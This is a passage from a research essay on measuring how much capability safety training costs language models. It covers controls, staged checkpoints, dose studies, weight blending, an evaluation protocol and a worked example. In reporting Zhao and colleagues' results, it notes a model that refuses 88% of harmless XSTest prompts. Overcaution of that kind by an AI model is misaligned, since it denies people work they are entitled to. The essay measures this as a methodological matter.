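In the first case, training on mathematics and code adds 9 points and alignment removes 3, so the usual subtraction shows a gain of 6. In the second, ordinary fine-tuning causes the entire loss, but the usual subtraction counts it as a loss from alignment. For instance, Yuan's preference training lowered routing accuracy by 30 points without any safety data.

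Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked base and instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models to forecast simulated epidemics that grow exponentially until an intervention ends the growth. At the longest horizon, post-training made the forecast error at least ten times larger on 41% of the epidemics for the 70-billion-parameter model and on 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. It had no such effect on series that grew linearly, so a general difficulty with the forecasting format can't explain the result. But the researchers point out that their contrast "bundles RLHF with broader post-training", so they can't tell which part of post-training made the forecasts worse.

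The formal definition of the tax has the same weakness. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues subtract the score of a model that has been through "one or more post-training stages", regardless of what else those stages taught it.

### Base models that have already seen instructions

A base model can also combine several kinds of training. Developers increasingly add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training, in which the model continues to predict text, but text that is of higher quality or closer to its later tasks. In *Alignment Pretraining*, midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions so that the models would know the format of the tests. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a base model from scratch on a mixture that included FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions.

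In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) continued training Qwen3 base models on about 180,000 conversations in a chat template and a similar number of plain-text documents. About a quarter of the underlying prompts were unsafe requests, and the rest were ordinary tasks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 34.1% to 6.6%, and the average score on general benchmarks rose from 47.6 to 73.1.

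The safety data could have reduced the model's capabilities despite that 25-point rise. The model scored 28.7% on HellaSwag before midtraining, close to chance, and 72.3% afterwards, most likely because it learned how to present its answers. A gain that large could hide a considerable loss from the safety data.

A checkpoint like this still counts as a model "before post-training", but using it as the base would understate the capability loss from alignment, just as using a safety-pretrained model would. When a developer doesn't disclose the training data, the tester can only say what the later stages changed.

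### The same pipeline with and without alignment

The comparison a tester wants starts from one checkpoint and trains it twice. Both versions go through the same stages with the same settings, but only one gets the alignment data. Then

loss from alignment = score of the control − score of the aligned model

Both versions are post-trained and are tested with the same chat template, which also avoids most of the format problems of testing a base model.

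The developer first has to decide which parts of post-training count as alignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty among the aims of post-training. If all three count, the control must omit helpfulness training as well as refusal training. The same document notes that refusal training works better when the data also contains helpful replies to ordinary prompts, so a dataset labelled "safety" may also teach helpfulness.

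The two versions should also match in the amount of data and computation. If the control leaves out 10,000 safety examples, it takes fewer training steps and has less opportunity to forget. If it gets 10,000 mathematics problems instead, it may improve at mathematics, and the difference in scores would then include that improvement as if it were capability loss from alignment. This comparison is fair for a developer with a fixed training budget, but it doesn't show that the safety data damaged any capability. A neutral replacement has the same length and format as the safety data and teaches nothing that the benchmark tests.

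*ThinkSafe* (2026) compares safety methods that had used training sets of different sizes, so it also retrains a rival method on ThinkSafe's prompts to match the data volume. This makes the comparison between the two safety methods fairer, but neither is a control without safety data.

Using identical data doesn't isolate the effect of alignment if the training procedure differs. Zhao and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same reasoning examples in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning, the model had a general score of 68.9, and 22.8% of harmful requests succeeded. With midtraining, its score was 74.7, and 7.5% of harmful requests succeeded.

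Finally, each version needs multiple training runs, because scores can vary by several points between random seeds. Few studies meet all these requirements, but some controls come close.

### Checkpoints after each stage

Some developers release a checkpoint from each stage of post-training, so a tester can see at which stage a score falls. If a score drops during supervised fine-tuning, the preference training that follows can't have caused that drop.

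Bansal and colleagues saved their 1-billion-parameter model at intervals during pretraining, then trained each checkpoint further on mathematics. They trained one version with RL, rewarding correct final answers, and others with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, using either one solution per problem or about 23. On six general benchmarks outside mathematics, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while RL left it almost unchanged.

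None of that data was related to alignment. A 6-point loss in a chat model could therefore be just the usual effect of supervised fine-tuning, so a model aligned that way needs a control that has also had supervised fine-tuning.

The listed learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was 40 times the one for RL, and larger steps may cause more forgetting, so the experiment doesn't prove that RL inherently causes less forgetting. Bansal and colleagues also tried averaging an RL update with a supervised one at every step. The resulting model's general scores stayed close to the base model's even though it also trained on worked solutions, so training on such solutions doesn't inevitably cause the loss.

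The effect of a stage also depends on what came before it. Bansal and colleagues found that pass@32 on GSM8K fell slightly when they applied RL after supervised fine-tuning, but rose when they applied it directly to the base model. The difference in scores between the checkpoints before and after RL therefore measures its effect on that particular model, which may differ from its effect on others.

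Checkpoints also can't separate the effects of different kinds of training data within a stage. In the mixture at the start of this section, the model learns from safety examples, code and logic puzzles during the same supervised fine-tuning, so the final checkpoint reflects all of them.

### Equal training on neutral data

Huang and colleagues measured a reasoning model immediately before and after safety training, which rules out the earlier reasoning training as the cause of the capability loss. But training on direct refusals lowered its MATH-500 score by about ten times as many points as training on longer, reasoned replies did. Since both datasets were about safety, much of the larger loss probably comes from the short, fixed reasoning that preceded each direct refusal. Training a control model on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would show how much.

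Zhao and colleagues provide the closest thing to such a control. They fine-tuned each base model on about 10,000 examples that were all general, all safety-related or half of each. The examples followed the same reasoning outline in every mix, so all versions learned a similar way of answering. In one set of runs, each model trained on answers that it had written itself, and in another it trained on answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the results for models without safety midtraining. The general score averages seven benchmarks, and a lower attack success rate means a safer model:

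| Model, source of answers | Attack success, general data | Attack success, safety data | General score, general data | General score, safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, own | 26.3 | 18.7 | 51.1 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Claude | 37.3 | 8.0 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, own | 13.6 | 9.9 | 59.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, Claude | 29.1 | 26.8 | 67.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, own | 11.6 | 9.2 | 70.7 | 72.7 |
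| Qwen3-8B, Claude | 20.4 | 7.0 | 77.6 | 77.6 |

In all six pairs, the model trained only on safety data scored at least as well as the model trained only on general data. If anything, the comparison favored general data, which could teach skills that the benchmarks test. In another nine pairs, where the models had already been trained on safety data in an earlier stage, those given general data scored 0.7 points higher on average, a difference that could easily be chance.

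A control is weak evidence about capability loss from alignment if the alignment data had hardly any effect, so it is important to check the attack success rates. Among the models trained on Claude's answers, the safety data lowered attack success by only 2.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. The smallest and largest models provide the best evidence. Their attack success rates fell by 29 and 13 points, respectively, while the general score rose by 2.9 points for one and stayed the same for the other.

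These results make a large capability loss unlikely for this kind of safety data at this scale, but they can't rule out a small one. Zhao and colleagues used at most 300 questions per benchmark, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.5 points without pairing. They also appear to have trained each version once, and they cut off every answer at 512 tokens, which would favour a training mix that taught the model to be brief. The safety examples contained reasoning about why a request was harmful, so the finding may not extend to refusals without such reasoning.

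### A helpful-only model

A helpful-only model is trained like the released model to follow instructions and give useful answers, but not to refuse harmful requests. Both models have also had the same training on mathematics and code, so comparing them isolates the effect of the harmlessness training.

Zhao and colleagues ran a small version of this comparison with RL. They trained one model on 5,000 general prompts and another on 5,000 prompts split evenly between general and safety tasks. A judge model scored the general answers only on how well they did the task. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, leaving out the safety prompts and rewards lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points, while general performance changed little. The mixed version trained on only half as many general prompts, so neither the safety training nor the loss of those prompts seems to have reduced general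 performance much here.

This control can't detect damage from the helpfulness training itself. If learning to write friendly, confident answers harms calibration, it harms both models equally, and the comparison shows no difference. If helpfulness counts as part of alignment, the comparison therefore measures only part of the capability loss from alignment. It also doesn't separate refusals from lost ability, so testers still have to count unattempted benchmark questions.

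A helpful-only model is a proper control if the developer branched it off before harmlessness training. If the developer instead fine-tuned the refusals out of a finished model, that model has had all the safety training plus further fine-tuning, so it may still have the capability loss that the tester wants to measure.

### Removing the safety data

The most direct control is to rerun the whole pipeline without the safety examples. If the score recovers, the safety examples contributed to the loss, at least in combination with the rest of the pipeline. But removing them also shrinks the dataset, and they may have been useful for other reasons.

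In an extreme example from pretraining, *Beyond Safe Data* removed all data related to unsafe outcomes as a safety measure, and accuracy on safe queries fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. The paper attributes the drop to lost knowledge, since many harmless questions depend on facts that also appear in unsafe texts. The result measures the loss from discarding that material, which is very different from the loss from teaching a model to behave safely.

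*Alignment Pretraining* removed data more carefully, replacing what it filtered out with repeated documents from the remaining text. The filter removed documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 48% on seven capability tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one. Because the replacements kept the dataset from shrinking, its size can't have caused the 1-point difference. They may not explain why the loss was so much smaller than in the other study, though, since the two studies removed different material.

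### A graded dose

If safety data lowers capability, more of it should usually lower capability further. Testing several amounts can reveal this trend, or show that capability drops only above a certain amount. It also gives stronger evidence than a single comparison, because chance is less likely to produce a steady trend across five models than a difference between two.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones. Adding general data reduced the capability loss and weakened the safety gains. But the total grew from 8,000 examples to 24,000, so the share of safety data and the amount of training changed together.

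Zhao and colleagues avoided this by fixing the total amount of midtraining data and varying the share of unsafe prompts from 0% to 100%. At 0%, 47% of harmful requests succeeded. At 100%, none did, but the general score fell to 45 and the model refused 88% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of prompts that only sound dangerous. At 25%, fewer than 10% of harmful requests succeeded, the model refused fewer than 10% of harmless ones, and the general score was above 81.

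The fall at 100% can't all count as damage from safety data. A model that refuses so many harmless requests probably refuses benchmark questions too. It also had no general examples to learn from, which alone can lower scores. In tests of their *SAVeR²* method, Sun and colleagues found that leaving general reasoning data out of safety training lowered general ability without making the model safer. If the total number of examples is fixed, each added safety example replaces a general one, so separating the two effects would require a second series that replaces general examples with neutral ones.

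A tester without access to the training data can vary the dose in the weights instead. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, blended base and instruction-tuned models using

W(λ) = W_base + λ(W_instruct − W_base)

where W is the full set of weights. At λ = 0 this is the base model, at λ = 1 it is the instruction-tuned one, and at λ = 0.5 every weight is halfway between. They tested 18 pairs in steps of one eighth on 21 language tasks with solved examples in the prompt. They also measured how often a judge preferred each model's replies to GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. These are four of the pairs:

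| Model | Base | Instruct | Best blend | λ of best blend | Change in AlpacaEval win rate from Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 5/8 | −5.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |

The base model scored higher in nine of the 18 pairs, which would be reported as a tax, and the instruction-tuned model scored higher in the other nine, which would be reported as a gain. But in 17 pairs, some blend of the two models scored higher than both. For Llama-3.1 8B, post-training appears to have added 1.9 points, yet undoing three eighths of the change in weights added another 1.2. We would expect this if post-training had both helped and harmed the model's use of solved examples, with the benefit outweighing the harm.

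A blend's higher score could have other explanations. Averaging the weights of related models can improve performance even when neither model is damaged, and İrsoy and colleagues note that Llama 3.3's developers had already averaged checkpoints. Choosing the best of several blends on the same tasks used to report its score also slightly inflates that score. İrsoy and colleagues use the blends as stand-ins for intermediate training checkpoints, which developers rarely release, but a halfway blend may differ from a model halfway through training.

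The blends also scale all the changes from post-training together, so they can't show whether safety training caused the harm. A developer with a proper control could use the same formula, replacing the base model with the control and the instruction-tuned model with the aligned one. The scaling would then apply only to the difference that alignment made.

### Adding the opposite ingredient

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to changing only one ingredient in a full pipeline. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and gave them all the same post-training. For some models, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents, such as news stories and research papers, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and does the right thing. The paper reports that these models lost 2 to 4 points compared with the model trained without these documents.

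The paper's appendix has a more informative control. Other models saw a similar volume of documents in which the AI makes the wrong choice. These are the average scores on the seven capability tests, in percent. The last column comes from models whose other training data had no documents about AI:

| When the documents were added | Good AI | Bad AI | Good AI, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 45 | 46 | 47 |
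| During midtraining | 47 | 48 | 48 |
| In a final billion tokens | 47 | 49 | 48 |
| Never | 49 | 49 | 48 |

Documents about badly behaved AI also lowered the average, by up to 3 points. Models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored only 1 or 2 points below those models. When the documents were present throughout training, PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55% with good examples and to 54% with bad ones, so the drop doesn't depend on whether the AI in the documents behaves well. The researchers suggest that scores may have fallen because the makers of the original web data had tuned it on several of these benchmarks, including PIQA, so adding almost anything else might lower them.

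Other drops are so erratic that they look more like variation between training runs than a consistent effect of alignment. Adding good examples late in training lowered MMLU from 53% to 47%, while bad examples left it at 52% or 53%. That loss looked specific to alignment, but it didn't recur in the filtered models, where good examples left MMLU at 52% or 53%. In those models, GSM8K instead fell from 35% to 24% when the documents were present throughout.

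The bad examples aren't a neutral control either. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action in 27% of test scenarios, compared with 35% for the model trained on neither kind, so the bad examples may also have taught something about good behaviour. Training on synthetic documents in the same styles, but about gardening or local history, would show the effect of the extra text alone.

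The researchers trained each version only once, at about $35,000 per model, and say they couldn't afford to measure the variation between seeds. Three full runs each of an aligned model and a control would cost about $210,000. Repeating only the last billion tokens and the post-training would be much cheaper, because every run could start from the same base model. It would also show whether the 2-point difference in the third row of the table is real.

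## A fair protocol, step by step

Repeating a training run helps only if the scores from each run are comparable, which depends on many choices about how to test the models. The steps below put those choices in an order that a small research group could follow. The group makes any choice that someone could adjust to favor a particular result before there are results.

1. Write down which quantity the estimate is for (performance as deployed, performance under strong elicitation, or potential after further training) and the smallest loss that would change a decision. For example: "Safety training lowers elicited accuracy on science questions by less than 3 points."

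2. Choose the models. The minimum is the base model, the aligned model, and a control that had the same post-training with neutral examples in place of the alignment data. Train the aligned model and the control several times each, in pairs that share a random seed.

3. Fix the benchmarks, the questions and the rules for excluding questions, then publish the plan with a date. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, provide a template for such a plan, which also asks evaluators to record and justify later departures from it. Exclusion rules matter because answer keys contain mistakes. Lambert cites a question in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written problems, that asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth. The official answer is oganesson, which is probably a solid and exists only when physicists make it. A group that finds such errors by checking the questions its aligned model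 got wrong will remove them unevenly. Lyu froze the questions before generating any replies and published a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits it.

4. Search for good prompts on separate development questions, trying the same number for each model. Log what changed each time, why, and what it did to the score, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on a new open model, shows what to avoid. Its researchers tried several prompts and protocols for one rival, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and reported the highest score on each benchmark, while the other models had default settings. This was generous to Gemma, but it makes the comparison uneven, and picking the highest test score also adds some luck.

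5. Run every model in plain text and in the chat template, with the same questions and solved examples. Before the main run, put a public model through the same software and try to reproduce a score its developers have published. The researchers behind *OPEN-1B* (2026) did this with OLMo 2 1B and matched its MMLU score of 26.9 exactly. Software faults can be severe. Lambert describes three bugs in the program that ran Kimi K2, which kept its rate of successful tool calls below 20%. After the fixes it was 99.9%, with the same weights.

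6. Give every model the same number of attempts, the same sampling procedure and a token limit that nearly all answers fit within. Report the share of answers that finished.

7. Save the full text of every reply, including special tokens, along with the prompt, settings and software version. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open model family from the research institute Ai2, gives a reason to keep the special tokens. When its researchers added chat markers to the data late in base-model training, the model began writing those markers in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.0. The researchers attribute most of the drop to answers that the scoring program could no longer read, which anyone looking at the raw replies would have noticed.

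8. Score the stored replies with at least two extractors that work differently, using the same rules for every model. Name the extractors and report how often each found an answer, especially for the base model. Then have people read a random sample without knowing which model wrote each reply. With 200 replies per model and an error rate of 5%, the sample measures that rate to within about 3 points. Add some replies on which the extractors disagree, but count them separately.

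9. Report refusals and other non-attempts separately, with the scores that would result if all of them were wrong and if all were right.

10. Compare the models question by question and across training seeds, and count the questions that went from right to wrong as well as the average change. The US standards institute, NIST, recommends a more advanced option in its document AI 800-3: generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate several sources of variation together. Its demonstration covers 22 models and three benchmarks, and it reports that these models often measure the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

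11. Publish the prompts, the replies and the code, including results for any benchmark that showed no change. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common file format and a public repository for evaluation results.

The same checks are useful for judging a published estimate. The middle column shows how each pitfall usually affects the measured loss.

| Pitfall | Effect on the measured loss | Check |
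|---|---|---|
| Aligned model tested without its chat template | too large | both models in both formats |
| Base model tested in a chat template | too small | both models in both formats |
| Extractor suits one model's way of answering | either | a second extractor and a hand-read sample |
| More prompt tuning for the aligned model | too small | equal search budgets, with scores at each stage |
| More varied attempts for the base model | too large | the same k and sampling procedure |
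| Answers cut off by the token limit | either | share of answers finished |
| Refusals counted as wrong answers | too large as a measure of ability | non-attempt rates and bounds |
| Benchmarks chosen after seeing results | either | a dated plan |
| Practice on the test task in post-training | too small | fresh questions in an unfamiliar style |
| Losses and gains that cancel | hidden | count of right-to-wrong changes |
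| Too few questions or training runs | either | an interval that covers both |
| Whole gap attributed to alignment | either | a control with neutral data |

### A worked estimate

In a hypothetical case, a group gives an 8-billion-parameter base model ordinary post-training that includes 10,000 safety examples. It tests the base and aligned models on 4,000 multiple-choice science questions, prompting both in plain text with five solved examples, and reports a loss of 12 points.

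A second group repeats the study using the protocol. It wants to measure elicited performance and sets 3 percentage points as the smallest loss that matters. It trains five aligned models and five controls, replacing the safety examples in the controls' training data with neutral ones of the same length and format. The aligned and control scores below are averages over the five runs, in percent correct.

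| Comparison | Reference model | Aligned model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | base, 70 | 58 | 12 |
| More tolerant extractor | base, 71 | 61 | 10 |
| Aligned model in its chat template | base, 71 | 64 | 7 |
| Refused questions asked again | base, 71 | 67 | 4 |
| Control instead of the base model | control, 68 | 67 | 1 |

The first group's extractor accepted only a line that began with "Answer:". The second group adds an extractor that accepts any clearly stated choice, which raises the base model's score by 1 point and the aligned model's by 3. The second group then reads a sample by hand and finds few remaining errors for either model.

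Next, the group compares formats. The base model does best in plain text and the aligned model in its chat template, so the group uses those two cells to compare elicited performance. In the chat template, the aligned model refuses 5% of the questions, mostly about toxic chemicals. The group asks these questions again, beginning the assistant's reply with "Answer:", and the model answers all of them. The new answers add 3 points to its score. The base model and the controls don't refuse any questions.

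The remaining gap between the base and aligned models is 4 points. The controls, which were trained without safety data, score 3 points below the base model, so ordinary post-training accounts for most of that gap. Some of those 3 points may still come from format, because the base model was tested in plain text and the controls in a chat template.

The control's 1-point lead over the aligned model is easier to interpret because both can use the same template. The lead is also 1 point in plain text, 63 to 62. The base model, however, leads the aligned model by 9 points in plain text but trails it by 5 in the chat template.

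To calculate an interval, the group first takes the difference between the control and the aligned model for each of the five seeds: 2.1, −0.4, 1.6, 0.3 and 1.4 points. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation is 1.02, so the standard error from training variation is 1.02/√5 = 0.46. The choice of questions adds a second source of error, which the group estimates at 0.40 from the question-by-question differences, averaged over the seeds. Combining the two gives

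SE = √(0.46² + 0.40²) = 0.61

Five pairs are too few for the usual multiplier of 1.96, so the group uses 2.78, the value from Student's t-distribution for five observations. The estimated loss from the safety data is 1.0 ± 1.7 points, a 95% interval from a gain of 0.7 to a loss of 2.7. This interval is slightly too wide, because both standard errors include some of the same random noise. The 90% interval, from a gain of 0.3 to a loss of 2.3, is inside the 3-point margin. The group can therefore say that any loss of elicited ability on this test is smaller than 3 points, but it can't say whether there is a loss.

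The loss is larger in deployment, where refused questions aren't asked again. The aligned model scores 64 and the control scores 68. The safety data lowers deployed accuracy by 4 points, 3 of them because of refusals.

### Why the order of corrections matters

From these results, someone might conclude that the extractor caused 2 points of the original 12, the format 3 and the refusals 3. But the group could have made the same corrections in another order. These are the aligned model's scores under every combination:

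| | Plain text, strict extractor | Plain text, tolerant extractor | Chat template, strict extractor | Chat template, tolerant extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals counted as wrong | 58 | 61 | 59 | 64 |
| Refused questions asked again | 59 | 62 | 62 | 67 |

The base model scores 70 with the strict extractor and 71 with the tolerant one. Subtracting the aligned scores from these gives the gap after each correction, and the points it removes:

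| Order of corrections | Extractor | Format | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor, format, refusals | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Format, refusals, extractor | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Refusals, extractor, format | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Average over all six orders | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The three corrections always add up to 8 points, but the format accounts for anywhere from 1 to 5 of them, depending on the order in which they are applied. The chat template makes the aligned model better at the questions, but it also makes the model behave more like an assistant, so it refuses more often and states its answers in places the strict extractor doesn't check. Switching to the template first gains only 1 point because the refusals and missed answers hide most of the improvement. If those two errors are corrected first, the switch gains all 5 points.

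The final row gives each correction's Shapley value, which is its effect averaged over every possible order of applying the corrections. This is a reasonable way to divide the total if someone needs a single figure for each cause, but it is a convention, and no experiment could show that 3 points truly belong to the format. Publishing the full table of scores is better, and it takes almost no extra work once the group has run both formats and asked the refused questions again, because the rest is re-scoring.

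### What existing standards cover

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) introduced OLMES, the most detailed standard for evaluating base models, because published scores for the same model differed so much. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, two sources gave Llama 3 8B 60.2% and 78.6%, both with 25 solved examples in the prompt. The lower score came from the cloze format, which scores the full text of each answer without showing the model the options, and the higher one came from showing it lettered options.

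OLMES specifies the exact prompt for ten multiple-choice tests, with five hand-picked examples for each. It tests every model in both the cloze and the lettered format and keeps the better score, which is a small prompt search with an equal budget. But it was made for base models, and Gu and colleagues left to future work how to extract answers and how to divide a prompt into chat messages. OLMES also samples 1,000 questions from any test with more than 1,500, except MMLU. That is sensible for ranking models that differ by 10 points, but if two models disagree on 10% of questions, a sample of 1,000 can reliably detect only a loss of about 2.8 points or more.

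Choosing a set-up by convention is also risky. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six Norwegian base models with two plausible set-ups and got largely opposite rankings. Across 26 small models in four languages, they found that using several prompts and five solved examples consistently helped. The cloze format suited small models, while lettered options became more competitive for larger ones. They judged a set-up by whether its scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. These criteria are useful for developing a base model, but a set-up could meet all three and still be unfair to an aligned one.

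An evaluator can run all four format cells with the settings in lm-evaluation-harness, but its chat-template guide doesn't say which comparison answers which question.

The International Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, offers broader government guidance. It says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that prompting may be fitted to each model when the aim is to find out what it can do. The same distinction is right for an estimate of the alignment tax. The Network also tells evaluators to check automatic scoring against human judgments, but it leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope. Its guidance builds on a voluntary US draft that NIST opened for comment in January 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*), which does include a part on analysing and reporting results.

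Recent reports on open models describe their tests carefully but test base and post-trained models separately. *Olmo 3* uses one set of tests for base models and another for chat models. In the chat set, every model runs without solved examples, at a temperature of 0.6 and with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and the report names the answer extractor for each test. The 32-billion-parameter base model scores 76.2 on MMLU in the base set, and the finished reasoning model scores 85.4 in the chat set. Subtracting the scores would suggest a gain of about 9 points, but the second score includes the benefit of written reasoning. *No Second Run* also reports base and post-trained results separately, which is reasonable as long as readers don't subtract one from the other.

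| Standard or report | Steps it covers | What a tax estimate still needs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMES | fixed questions, prompts and examples; published code | chat formats, extractors, controls |
| lm-evaluation-harness chat guide | settings for each format | a rule for choosing and comparing formats |
| International Network | target quantity, choice of tests, prompt log, checked scoring | controls and interpretation |
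| Carro and colleagues | dated plan, record of departures from it | settings for base and aligned models |
| *Olmo 3* | fixed tests, matched sampling for chat models, named extractors, scores after each training stage | base and chat models on the same tests, a control without safety data |
| *OPEN-1B* | fixed software, a reproduced public score | aligned model and controls |
| *No Second Run* | listed settings, separate base and post-trained results | equal prompt search, controls |

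Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), the successor to OLMES, is the closest thing to ready-made software for the analysis. It reports a standard error and the smallest detectable difference for each score, compares two checkpoints question by question, and records every run in the same format. A group would still have to choose the formats and train the control itself.

### Costs and a smaller version

In the worked example, training takes far more compute than testing. The base model, five aligned models and five controls each answer 4,000 questions in two formats, for a total of 88,000 replies. At 500 tokens each, that is 44 million tokens, or about six hours on a single GPU that generates 2,000 tokens a second. Trying 30 prompts on 300 development questions for each of the three kinds of model adds another two hours. Two people who each read 200 replies per kind of model, at a minute a reply, need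 20 hours in total. If one full post-training run takes a day on eight GPUs, the ten runs take 1,920 GPU hours.

With models that write 10,000 tokens per answer, the main test would take 20 times as long, about five days. *Olmo 3* reports that evaluation used 10% to 20% of the computing budget during development of its 7-billion-parameter model. Lambert estimates that a thorough run of a modern suite of agent tasks costs over $100,000, so a small group should probably stick to questions with short answers.

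The largest saving comes from repeating only the training stage that contains the alignment data, starting every run from the same checkpoint. The result then applies only to that stage. A group can also cut the number of runs, though not below three pairs. Given the spread in the example, training variation alone would produce a 95% interval of about ±1.3 points with five pairs, ±2.5 with three and ±9 with two.

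A group on a tight budget could use 2,000 questions on one ability, ten prompts per model, and three pairs of runs. It could test the less suitable formats on 500 of the questions, which is enough to detect a format effect of 6 points or more. It should still keep every reply, use a second extractor, and count non-attempts, because these steps take hardly any computing time.

A group that can't train models can still compare released checkpoints, as long as it claims only to have measured the effect of a training stage. *Olmo 3* reports scores that allow this comparison on PopQA, a test of factual recall. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 33.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 37.0 after preference training and 31.9 after RL. Further RL lowered the score to 30.9. Scores varied by only about 0.2 points between repeated runs, so the 5-point drop during RL is far too large to be sampling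 noise. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the drop was 1 point. The earlier safety examples can't have caused these losses on their own, because the score was still rising after the model had trained on them.

### When developers withhold the models

Outsiders can't run this protocol on most leading commercial models. Without the base model, they can't fill two of the four format cells or measure any change since pretraining. They would also need a helpful-only model or another control to separate the effects of safety training from those of the rest of post-training. Comparing a new release with the previous one doesn't help much, because developers usually change the pretraining, post-training and safety filters together.

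Chat-only access also leaves the aligned model's plain-text cell empty. An interface that accepts raw text and returns probabilities would let outsiders fill both of that model's cells, even if the weights stayed private.

Outsiders can still measure a released model's performance as deployed. They can count refusals, check extractors, calculate bounds and compare the model with other products, but none of these measurements shows how alignment training affected its abilities.

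Developers have reason to withhold these checkpoints, since a helpful-only model answers dangerous requests and a base model is valuable to competitors. But nobody has to release weights to estimate the tax. A developer could run the base model, a helpful-only model and the released model on public benchmarks, then publish one row per question with the model, format, training seed, extracted answer and result (right, wrong or no attempt). Outsiders could then calculate paired differences, intervals and right-to-wrong changes. OpenAI did part of this when it published GPT-4's scores on each exam before and after RLHF, but it didn't include answers to individual questions.

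The developer should publish the replies to harmless questions along with the extracted answers, so that others can check the extractor. For sensitive subjects, it could show the replies to an independent evaluator and publish a hash of the file. The evaluator could later confirm that nobody had changed the file, though a hash can't prove that the developer ran the test properly. A stronger arrangement would let the evaluator choose the questions and prompts, with the developer running them on its own computers.

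Developers could also say more about how they chose their tests. Carro and colleagues find that, in recent system cards, some of the largest developers give very little information about why they include particular benchmarks or whether they ran others without reporting the results. According to Lambert, labs work to improve their scores on about 50 priority tests and report a subset at the end, and none discloses which public benchmarks it kept out of that process. Publishing a list of those benchmarks would reveal nothing dangerous and would let outsiders see which scores are most likely to hide a loss.

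If even question-level results are too sensitive to publish, a developer could train a smaller model with and without its alignment data and publish both versions, or only their scores. This would test the data and the method at a fraction of the cost. The result might not carry over to the full-size model, as the PopQA scores of the two Olmo 3 sizes suggest. The developer would therefore need to repeat the comparison at two or three sizes to see whether the loss grows or shrinks with size.
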